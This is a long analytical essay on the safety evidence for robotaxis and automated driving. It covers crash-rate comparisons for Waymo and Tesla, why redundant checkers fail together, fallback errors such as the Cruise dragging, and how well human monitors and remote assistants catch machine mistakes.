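The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, produced such a study in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. These include scrapes that no human driver would report, so the researchers read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159 of the 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies.

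Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure even though the method was different.

Some of the results are less favorable or less certain. Waymo's overall rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and was 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure depends on two crashes. Its cars collided with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate, but that figure depends on three crashes, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other suburbs where Waymo didn't drive.

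Teoh and colleagues also provide evidence on needless braking, which should cause a car to be hit from behind more often. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven ones. The uncertainty interval just includes no difference, so the two rates may be about the same. Either result is hard to reconcile with frequent needless braking. Waymo's cars ran into the back of others 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

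About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which makes injury figures look better because an empty car has no passengers to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven crashes in the share that injure somebody. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes did. That is a good answer, and having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

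Jang found other problems in the federal reports. Waymo records its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one. A researcher who selects only the crashes with no operator therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a poor measure of damage. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, probably because fleets tow any car that can't resume driving by itself.

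The companies also write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to read these accounts and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. The contact points indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the accounts. The companies may not be hiding anything, but a reader who relies on their descriptions will probably underestimate how often their cars hit other vehicles.

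### Tesla and the missing miles

Outsiders can't repeat this exercise for other companies' cars. Companies have to report crashes, but they don't have to report how far their cars drive or whether a human was supervising. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it is impossible to know how common crashes are in the other companies' fleets without their mileage.

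Tesla has released some totals. In July, Compton reported 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one such incident every 127,000 miles, more than five times the average driver's rate of major collisions.

Tesla's October figures are better evidence, if they are right. According to a machine-written brief on the Chinese news site DoNews, Tesla's first safety report on the driverless service covers about 3.1 million miles in seven cities up to 18 October 2026, during which the cars injured nobody, deployed no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla calculates from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. Because the service had none, the upper bound on its expected number is about three, or a third of the human rate. That comparison depends on Tesla's choice of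 benchmark. The distance is also too short to compare death rates, because average drivers would cause about 0.03 deaths in 3.1 million miles.

A month later, Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, described eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. This may not contradict the earlier account. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the eight happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h, and that both crashes with injuries were during faster tests with a driver on board. The number of crashes alone can't show whether the Cybercab is dangerous, because nobody has published how far it has driven.

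On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it wasn't clear whether the total includes supervised driving. If it doesn't, the fleet drove more than twice as far in six weeks as in all the time before. A fast-growing service could do that, but it seems at least as likely that the total includes supervised miles.

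Tesla's much longer record with its supervised software has a different weakness, because the mix of roads keeps changing. Motorhead reports that city driving rose from 36% of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 safety report to 42% in the October 2026 one. City streets have more junctions and pedestrians than motorways, so the overall crash rate could rise even if the software got slightly better on both. Motorhead, a persistent critic of Tesla, takes the rising crash rate as a sign of decline. A researcher would need crash and mileage figures for each type of road to tell the two explanations apart.

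### Whose record is it?

Even perfect crash and mileage data would describe the whole system that produced them. Suppose a driving model makes d dangerous choices per million miles, and a fraction m of them get past every safeguard and cause a crash. The record reveals only the product:

r = d × m

A model that has no safeguards and makes one dangerous choice in five million miles will crash once over that distance. A model that makes 100 dangerous choices over the same distance will also crash once if its safeguards stop 99 of them. Their crash records would be identical, but only the first model could safely drive alone.

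Waymo's record therefore reflects its driving model together with its validation layer, remote staff, maps and choice of streets. Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely. Its cities also get little or no snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. An 82% reduction in injury crashes is strong evidence for that combination in those places, but it doesn't show that a single end-to-end model would do as well without the other parts.

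The record also can't show that the checks are necessary, because there is no record of the same cars without them. Waymo says that after 200 million miles "the data is clear" that cameras alone aren't enough. It may be right, but those miles can't show this, because its cars drove all of them with lidar and radar as well.

Tesla's driverless record comes closer to a test of one network, because its cars have fewer safeguards on board. However, the cars still rely on remote staff and operate in a limited area. Tesla's supervised record is even less suitable, because customers can brake before the software hits something. The statistics then show no crash, which makes the software look safer than it is.

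### Data that would separate the parts

The first step is to collect the data IIHS asks for. Companies would report their miles every month, by city and by whether a human was supervising. Each crash would appear once in the federal database, with injuries graded on the scale police already use. The record would show whether the software, a person on board or a remote driver was in control just before impact. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for every fleet without reading hundreds of narratives. Breaking down miles by road type and by whether passengers were on board would also help.

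Researchers could also compare fleets with different designs on the same streets. Waymo and Tesla both already have cars in Austin. Suppose one fleet has Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other has twice that. Each fleet would have to drive about 35 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the second fleet's rate were only 50% higher, each would need about 120 million miles. Tesla's ten million miles are too few to detect either difference, even if all of them were driverless.

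Such a comparison would still leave the cause uncertain, because the two companies' cars differ in sensors, maps and training as well as in their checkers. Intervention data would be more useful. If Waymo published how often its validation layer blocks a path, and replayed each blocked path in simulation to see whether a crash would have followed, outsiders could estimate d and m separately. Waymo would also need to publish and replay remote assistants' instructions and supervisors' takeovers. These estimates would depend on the simulator, but an independent laboratory could test it on real crashes.

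Tesla could run a similar test without changing how its cars drive, by installing a checker that records every path it would have blocked but cannot block any. After tens of millions of miles, engineers could compare those records with what happened on the road. If the checker had flagged paths shortly before most of the serious crashes and seldom at other times, it would be hard to defend letting the network decide alone. If it had flagged mainly harmless manoeuvres and missed the crashes, Tesla would have much better evidence for its position than a total of miles driven.

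## Do checks and fallbacks work when they are needed?

A crash record doesn't show how much of a vehicle's safety comes from its driving model and how much from its safeguards, so the case for checks needs evidence of how well the checks work. A checker adds little if it fails in the same situations as the model it monitors, and a fallback can do harm if it is based on a mistaken understanding of what has happened.

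### Why two safeguards fail together

Suppose a driving model and its checker each fail once in 10,000 demands, a demand being a situation where the car must act to avoid a crash. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands:

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

Now suppose that 5% of each one's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as dirt on a sensor they share. Those failures alone happen five times in a million demands:

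0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005

The joint failure rate is now 500 times worse. If the shared proportion stayed at 5%, making both components ten times more reliable would improve the joint rate tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The checker is still worth having, because it prevents 95% of the model's failures and so makes the car about 20 times safer. But a company that assumed the two components fail independently would claim the car was 10,000 times safer.

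Failures can also coincide when the two components share nothing. In Littlewood and Rushby (2012), *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, the explanation is that some demands are harder than others. If one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Let θ be the chance that a separately developed program fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs,

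P(one fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose the programs never fail on 99% of scenes, and each fails 1% of the time on the rest, perhaps scenes with people in dark clothes on wet, unlit roads. Each program still fails once in 10,000 scenes, but both fail on the same scene once in a million, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

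### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence, which Butler and Finelli cite, is a 1986 experiment on ordinary programs, not AI. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and Knight and Leveson accepted only programs that passed 200 random tests.

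They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

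In one pair, a program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them. By chance, they should have shared less than one failure. Using the second program to check the first would have given no protection against these failures, even though the two programs were written by different authors 2,000 miles apart.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Some programmers, for example, tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch random slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, careful testing improves each program but raises the proportion of its remaining failures that other programs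 share.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a second program would still have caught about 98% of failures. By their published counts, the average program failed 702 times in a million, and the average pair failed together about 13 times. Independent programs would have failed together less than once. The second program might have caught slightly more than 98%, because two programs that both fail can give different wrong answers, which a comparison would reveal. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and they warned that other applications might give different results. Their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long.

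Driving networks trained by different teams can learn the same flaws. Jaeger's study found that several leading research models relied on the same shortcut to steer, and Wu and colleagues found that several planners tended to ignore route commands. Neither study measured how often two models fail in the same scene, so neither provides a replacement for the 5% figure. But their findings make it hard to assume that a second network would have different weaknesses just because another team trained it.

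Language models have made it cheap to write extra versions of ordinary software, which removes the old objection of expense. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with writing many versions from one specification as a result. But if one language model writes ten versions, all ten could get the specification wrong in the same way, and together they would then be little more reliable than a single version.

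### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a valid way to multiply two probabilities. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The first has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The second is hard-wired and much simpler. An engineer might plausibly claim that the second system, unlike the first, has no design faults.

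Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect". Perfect here means that it will never suffer the critical failure, however long it runs. The claim may be wrong, so they give it a probability. Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand, and p_B the chance that the simple one is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The two probabilities can be multiplied because a hard demand can make the complex system fail, but it can't make the simple system more likely to have a design fault. Any such fault has been there since engineers built the system. The result is cautious because it assumes that a faulty simple system would fail every time the complex one did. If p_A and p_B are both 1 in 1,000, the probability that both systems fail on a given demand is at most 1 in a million.

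The formula treats p_A and p_B as known, but assessors have to estimate both, and one misunderstanding of what the system should do could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for faults common to both systems. If C is 1 in 100,000, the bound rises from one in a million to about 11 in a million, and C accounts for nearly all of it.

A reactor is safe once it has shut down, but a car has to keep driving, so the closer comparison is their model of a monitor that watches a working system:

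risk ≤ c₁ (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2)

| Symbol | Missed dangers (subscript 1) | False alarms (subscript 2) |
|---|---|---|
| c | cost of one missed danger | cost of one false alarm |
| M | rate due to parts that both systems share | rate due to parts that both systems share |
| F | F_A: how often the main system does something dangerous | F_B2: how often a faulty monitor raises a false alarm |
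| P_B | chance that the monitor has a fault of this kind | chance that the monitor has a fault of this kind |

Suppose a taxi's driving model makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If the two share no components, a danger gets past both at most once in 10 million hours. If they share a sensor that fails once in 200,000 hours and leaves both unable to detect danger, that becomes about once in 196,000 hours. Further work on proving the monitor correct would then barely reduce the risk, but adding a second kind of sensor could reduce it a great deal.

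This argument doesn't apply to a learned checker, because nobody could credibly claim that a large network is perfect. It could apply to the 32-line checker that Jackson and colleagues proved correct, but only for the narrow property it tests, that the road is clear for the car's stopping distance.

### Alarms at the wrong moment

The second half of the formula covers false alarms, a risk created by adding the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that a 1 in 1,000 chance of the monitor being imperfect is good enough for missed dangers, because the main system seldom fails. But false alarms can happen even when the main system is working, so they may require a chance nearer one in a million, unless thorough testing shows that they are rare or the response to them is harmless.

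An incident with conventional automation shows how a check can go wrong. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. An onboard monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the data system, and the pilots' main instruments temporarily went blank when they most needed them.

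The monitor did what its specification required, so proving its code correct would not have helped. As Littlewood and Rushby put it, "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". A car's checker could make the same mistake if it dismissed an object approaching at 150 km/h as a sensor error, because some drivers go that fast.

The other incident followed from suppressing an alarm. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power from two engines because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, so the independent check depended on the systems it was meant to check. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers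 probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers normally had better data.

They proposed monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This would have revealed an uneven distribution early in the flight, with few false alarms. The equivalent for a taxi is to compare the length of clear road ahead with the car's stopping distance, whether or not the driving software reports a fault.

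Automatic emergency braking gives the best large-scale comparison of vehicles with and without a safety layer. IIHS has found that cars with this feature and a collision warning run into the back of other vehicles about half as often as cars without them. However, these cars have human drivers, who often crash because they aren't paying attention. An AI driver doesn't get distracted, so a safety layer would have fewer mistakes of that kind to catch. Its benefit could therefore be much smaller, although it could be larger for strange errors that people don't make.

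### What Waymo's safeguards share

Waymo's driver and several of its safeguards could fail from a common cause because they derive from the same foundation model. Waymo adapts that model into a driving model, a simulator, and a Critic that searches recordings for bad driving, then trains smaller models to imitate each one. When the Critic flags a bad manoeuvre, Waymo trains the driver on better alternatives, tests the new version in the simulator, and has the Critic verify the improvement.

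Waymo presents the Critic as the answer to the danger that the driver could end up "grading its own homework", but it is only a partial answer if the Critic has inherited the driver's misconceptions. Suppose the shared foundation model tends to mistake a child crouching at the kerb for a rubbish bin. The driver passes too close, the simulator generates bins that never move, and the Critic rates the clearance as adequate. Agreement among the three is then very weak evidence that the driving was safe.

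Waymo has some protection against this. The Critic can study a recording after the event, which may show the supposed bin standing up and walking away. Slower but more independent checks include human experts' judgement of whether a release is ready, tests on closed courses, and crash reports, which don't come from the foundation model.

The onboard validation layer has to work in a fraction of a second, without hindsight. It seems to use the foundation model's list of objects. Waymo's two accounts don't specify whether the layer also detects objects itself, was trained on different data, or runs on its own computer.

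The first question, whether the layer relies entirely on the AI driver's list of objects, matters most. A layer that relied only on this list could reject a path that ran too close to a listed cyclist, but it couldn't protect a cyclist the driver had missed. A layer that also read the raw lidar might detect that cyclist and brake. Waymo could answer the question with a simple simulation that deletes a cyclist from the driver's list but leaves her in the sensor data, and publish how often the layer brakes.

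### The Cruise dragging

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so it set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching nearly 8 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

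The taxi's worst error was its fallback maneuver, which moved the car and dragged the woman. Staying where it was would have prevented the dragging. One of the side cameras still captured her legs, but the software did not keep track of her. It therefore moved the car based on a wrong assessment of the collision, without a separate check that the car was clear to move.

After a collision that may have involved a person, the safer default is for the car to stay still until a human or an independent sensor has confirmed that nobody is under or beside it. Cruise had an understandable reason for making its cars pull over, since some had blocked emergency crews that August. But a car that moves unnecessarily may crush somebody, which is much worse than the delay usually caused by staying put.

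In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened again every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, ordinary road testing would be very unlikely to find the fault. Engineers have to create the situation deliberately, so they need to anticipate that the car could be wrong about what it has just hit.

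### The Airbus A320 that pitched down

Switching controllers can be risky even when both work properly. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025).

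The A320's elevator aileron computers (ELACs) turn commands into movements of the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. They are conventional automation, with no learned model. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it and probably occurred during a switchover between ELACs.

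Airbus traced the problem to a new version of the ELAC software. In a notice to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, it described a vulnerability to solar flares. Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. But according to SIDC's *Single event upset*, no solar proton storm was under way at the time, so most specialists think a cosmic ray is a more likely cause than solar radiation.

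Flight computers should keep working when radiation flips a bit. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. Three channels can do the same calculation and outvote one that radiation has disturbed, or the software can keep three copies of each critical value and repair a corrupted copy from the others. Daniels, an engineer who has worked on Airbus software, suspects that the new software version added a function that the other channels didn't cross-check, but he makes clear that this is a guess.

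The NTSB has not finished its investigation. Its factual report lists the ELAC's software design only as a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus's preliminary assessment, so the cause is less certain than much of the coverage suggested.

European and American regulators acted before they were certain, ordering airlines on 28 November 2025 to replace or modify the affected computers before flying again, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a repair base. The American order, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), warns that a similar malfunction could push an aircraft beyond what its structure can withstand. The main remedy was to restore the previous software. Airbus said about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

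Several computers on each aircraft protect against a particle that hits one of them, but a weakness in their shared software is present in every computer across the fleet. Driverless taxis face the same risk whenever a company installs an update. The older software was a good fallback for Airbus because airlines had long experience with it. A taxi company has similar protection if it keeps its last proven version ready to reinstall and that version still works with the current sensors and maps.

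### Which checks are worth their cost

The most valuable check is usually the one that has least in common with the driving model, even if it is much less capable. In an invented example, a driving model makes 1,000 dangerous choices. In 300 of them it missed an object, and in the other 700 it detected every object but misjudged the gap or the speed. The table shows how many of these choices would get past each kind of check, using invented success rates.

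| Check | Missed objects | Misjudgements | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second computer running the same model | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| A gap rule that uses the model's object list | 300 | 35 | 335 |
| A simple obstacle check with its own distance sensor | 60 | 420 | 480 |
| The gap rule and the obstacle check together | 60 | at most 35 | at most 95 |

The second computer guards only against hardware faults. On its own, the obstacle check looks worse than the gap rule because it reacts only to what is already in the way. Together, the two leave fewer than a tenth of the dangerous choices, and that result doesn't assume that their failures are independent. If the obstacle check caught none of the 35 misjudgements that the gap rule missed, the total would still be 95.

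Letting either check stop the car causes more needless braking because their false alarms add up. Two checks that each brake needlessly once in 1,000 hours could together do so once in 500 hours. Requiring both to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would also remove most of the protection, because the gap rule can never confirm an object that isn't on its list. A better compromise is to let either check slow the car gently at first and to reserve hard braking for almost certain collisions.

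The separate sensor also costs money, which matters to a company like Tesla that wants to build cheap cars with cameras alone. A second network using the same cameras would be cheaper, but glare, darkness or mud could obscure the view for both networks.

Testing the fallback takes comparatively few resources. Engineers can give the car's software false information in simulation, such as reporting a side impact when a person is actually under the bumper, and observe the response. They can also flip bits in the car's memory during a switchover between computers, or cut the radio link just as the car sends a request for help.

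## Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

When software can't handle a situation, transport companies usually rely on a person in one of three roles. Monitors watch a machine continuously and step in when it goes wrong, as anyone using Tesla's supervised software must. Remote assistants wait for a driverless car to send a question. Approvers review the machine's plan and accept or change it before the machine acts. Decades of research show that people are poor monitors. They seem to do better at answering questions and approving plans, although the companies hold most of the evidence and publish little of it.

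### The hardest moments and the least practice

Much of the research on supervision starts from *Ironies of Automation*, a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She wrote about conventional automation in industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument is about how supervising machines affects people, so it also applies to AI.

Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, often because they think the operator is unreliable. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill with the controls and the ability to diagnose a fault. Both fade without practice, so someone who once ran a plant well by hand may be almost a beginner after years of watching a computer run it. Machines also tend to fail in abnormal conditions, when taking over requires more skill than usual.

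The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a film has a few seconds to do the same. Bainbridge concluded that automation "can make the difficult parts of the human operator’s task more difficult", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020).

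Improving the machine can therefore make its human supervisor worse at catching its mistakes. In an invented example, a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every million miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes a dangerous mistake only every 100,000 miles. If the driver, with little left to do, now catches only 80% of them, one gets through every 500,000 miles, and the improved car is twice as dangerous. If the driver still catches 95%, one gets through every two million miles, and the car is twice as safe. A company can't predict from Bainbridge's argument which of these will happen, but the argument does mean that it can't calculate the benefit of new software by assuming the human will catch the same share of mistakes as before.

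She suggested keeping operators in practice by having them run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or train regularly on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators learn least on the job. Few carmakers ask their customers to do similar training.

### Taking over after an alert

In a car with Level 3 automation, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. Researchers have run many experiments on how long the driver then needs to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. The driver may make that input well before understanding what is happening.

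The largest pooled result comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20. People were slower when holding a phone or tablet, or looking at something other than the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert made a sound or vibrated, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Researchers are still looking for better alerts, and *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) examines reminders that combine a smell with a sound.

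Whether 2.7 seconds is fast enough depends on how early the alert comes. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a driving-simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while participants did a memory task. When a collision was seven seconds away, the car alerted them to take over.

At that speed, a car travels 194 metres in seven seconds. A driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds has used 75 metres and has 119 left, while hard braking at 8 m/s² takes about 48 metres. A driver who brakes within about five seconds can still stop in time, but one who needs six seconds hits the obstacle. The average takeover time is a slightly misleading guide to safety because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash.

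Experiments like this one probably make drivers look better than they are. The Delft researchers explained the system's limits to participants beforehand, and the request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the car began driving itself. Participants couldn't predict the exact moment, but they knew it would come soon, unlike a commuter whose car has driven faultlessly for months.

A more serious limitation is that the car in these experiments always detects when it needs help. The results support giving a person control after a clear alert with several seconds to spare, but they provide very little evidence about whether people notice a mistake that the car has missed.

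### Mistakes that trigger no alert

Bainbridge cited older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for rare signals. She concluded that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch something that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm would have to monitor it instead, and somebody would then have to notice when the alarm failed.

Supervisors can also fail to step in while watching the road. In a test-track experiment reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), 76 drivers supervised a car that steered and braked for itself very reliably. The car then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) drove into the object while looking at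 it, apparently because they had come to expect the car to avoid it.

In early 2024, two Fords running BlueCruise were involved in fatal crashes on American motorways. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered just before impact. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes.

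BlueCruise has a camera that monitors the driver, who is supposed to monitor the car. The NTSB found that the camera missed glances away from the road and couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it. A better camera would catch more of these lapses, but Victor and colleagues' results suggest that it would still miss a driver who is looking straight at an obstacle and waiting for the car to brake.

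### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The woman behind the wheel was a paid safety driver, unlike Ford's customers, who had no special training. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the crash among its completed cases.

The investigators found that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, but never as a pedestrian, and it didn't correctly predict her path. It recognised the danger about 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre. Uber had added the pause because false alarms had been making the cars brake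 needlessly. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and was relying on the safety driver instead.

The safety driver was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the immediate cause. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

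The investigators described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works. They also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly and supervising its safety drivers poorly. The company had cameras in the cabin, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, so nobody else was in the car to tell the driver to put her phone away.

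Uber disabled two automatic safeguards and relied on one person to replace them, for hours at a time, with almost nothing to do. One can hold the driver responsible and still think this arrangement was likely to fail with somebody else in her seat. Continuous monitoring is easiest to justify on short test drives of immature software, where mistakes are frequent enough to keep people alert, and when a second person or an effective camera checks that they are. It becomes harder to justify as the software improves.

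### Seven letters about remote assistance

Driverless taxi companies avoid the vigilance problem by not asking anyone to watch. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and all seven replied. According to *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's trucks send a request when they meet something like an unusual road closure, and a specialist responds with information or advice. If nobody responds, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

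Requests normally start with the vehicle. According to Waymo's letter, its agents don't watch a car or a group of cars, and they return to a common pool after each answer. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it. At Tesla, a passenger can also start a call. Companies differ more in what the remote human may then do and in the signal delay between car and human, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compares in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

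| Company | What the remote human may do | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, or direct the vehicle to stop | 300 ms to the human, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
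| Tesla | Change the path, nudge the car a short distance or, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo also has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company says they have used it only in training.

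Markey's office treats the delays as a serious risk, citing research that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The concern applies most to Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets staff drive cars remotely in service. Staff can take control only when the car is stationary or almost stationary, but Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla filed a crash with federal regulators as a remote operator collision.

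A signal delay of a quarter of a second hardly matters when a remote agent is advising a stopped car. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", most of which must be the time the agent needs to look and decide. Waiting for an available agent may add far more delay than sending the signal across the Pacific.

Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night, while May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. May Mobility's schedule fits the research on vigilance much better, although answering occasional questions is less tiring than staring at a road.

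All seven companies say their vehicles can reject bad advice. Waymo cites a promotional video in which a car delayed following an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality.

None of the seven disclosed how often its staff step in. Waymo called the number of requests a trade secret and "not material", saying its cars resolve the vast majority of questions before an agent answers. A raw count of requests would indeed make the cars look more dependent on people than they are, but Waymo could also publish how many answers the cars used. It scores its agents on whether their answers are correct, so it must know roughly how often they are wrong. Those figures would show better than any simulator experiment whether remote humans catch mistakes, miss them or add new ones.

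Remote assistance can't correct a mistake that the car's software doesn't flag as uncertain, because the car sends no request for help.

### The wrong answer in Austin

Asking a human can also turn a machine's correct decision into a wrong one. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, as Texas law requires. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

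The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

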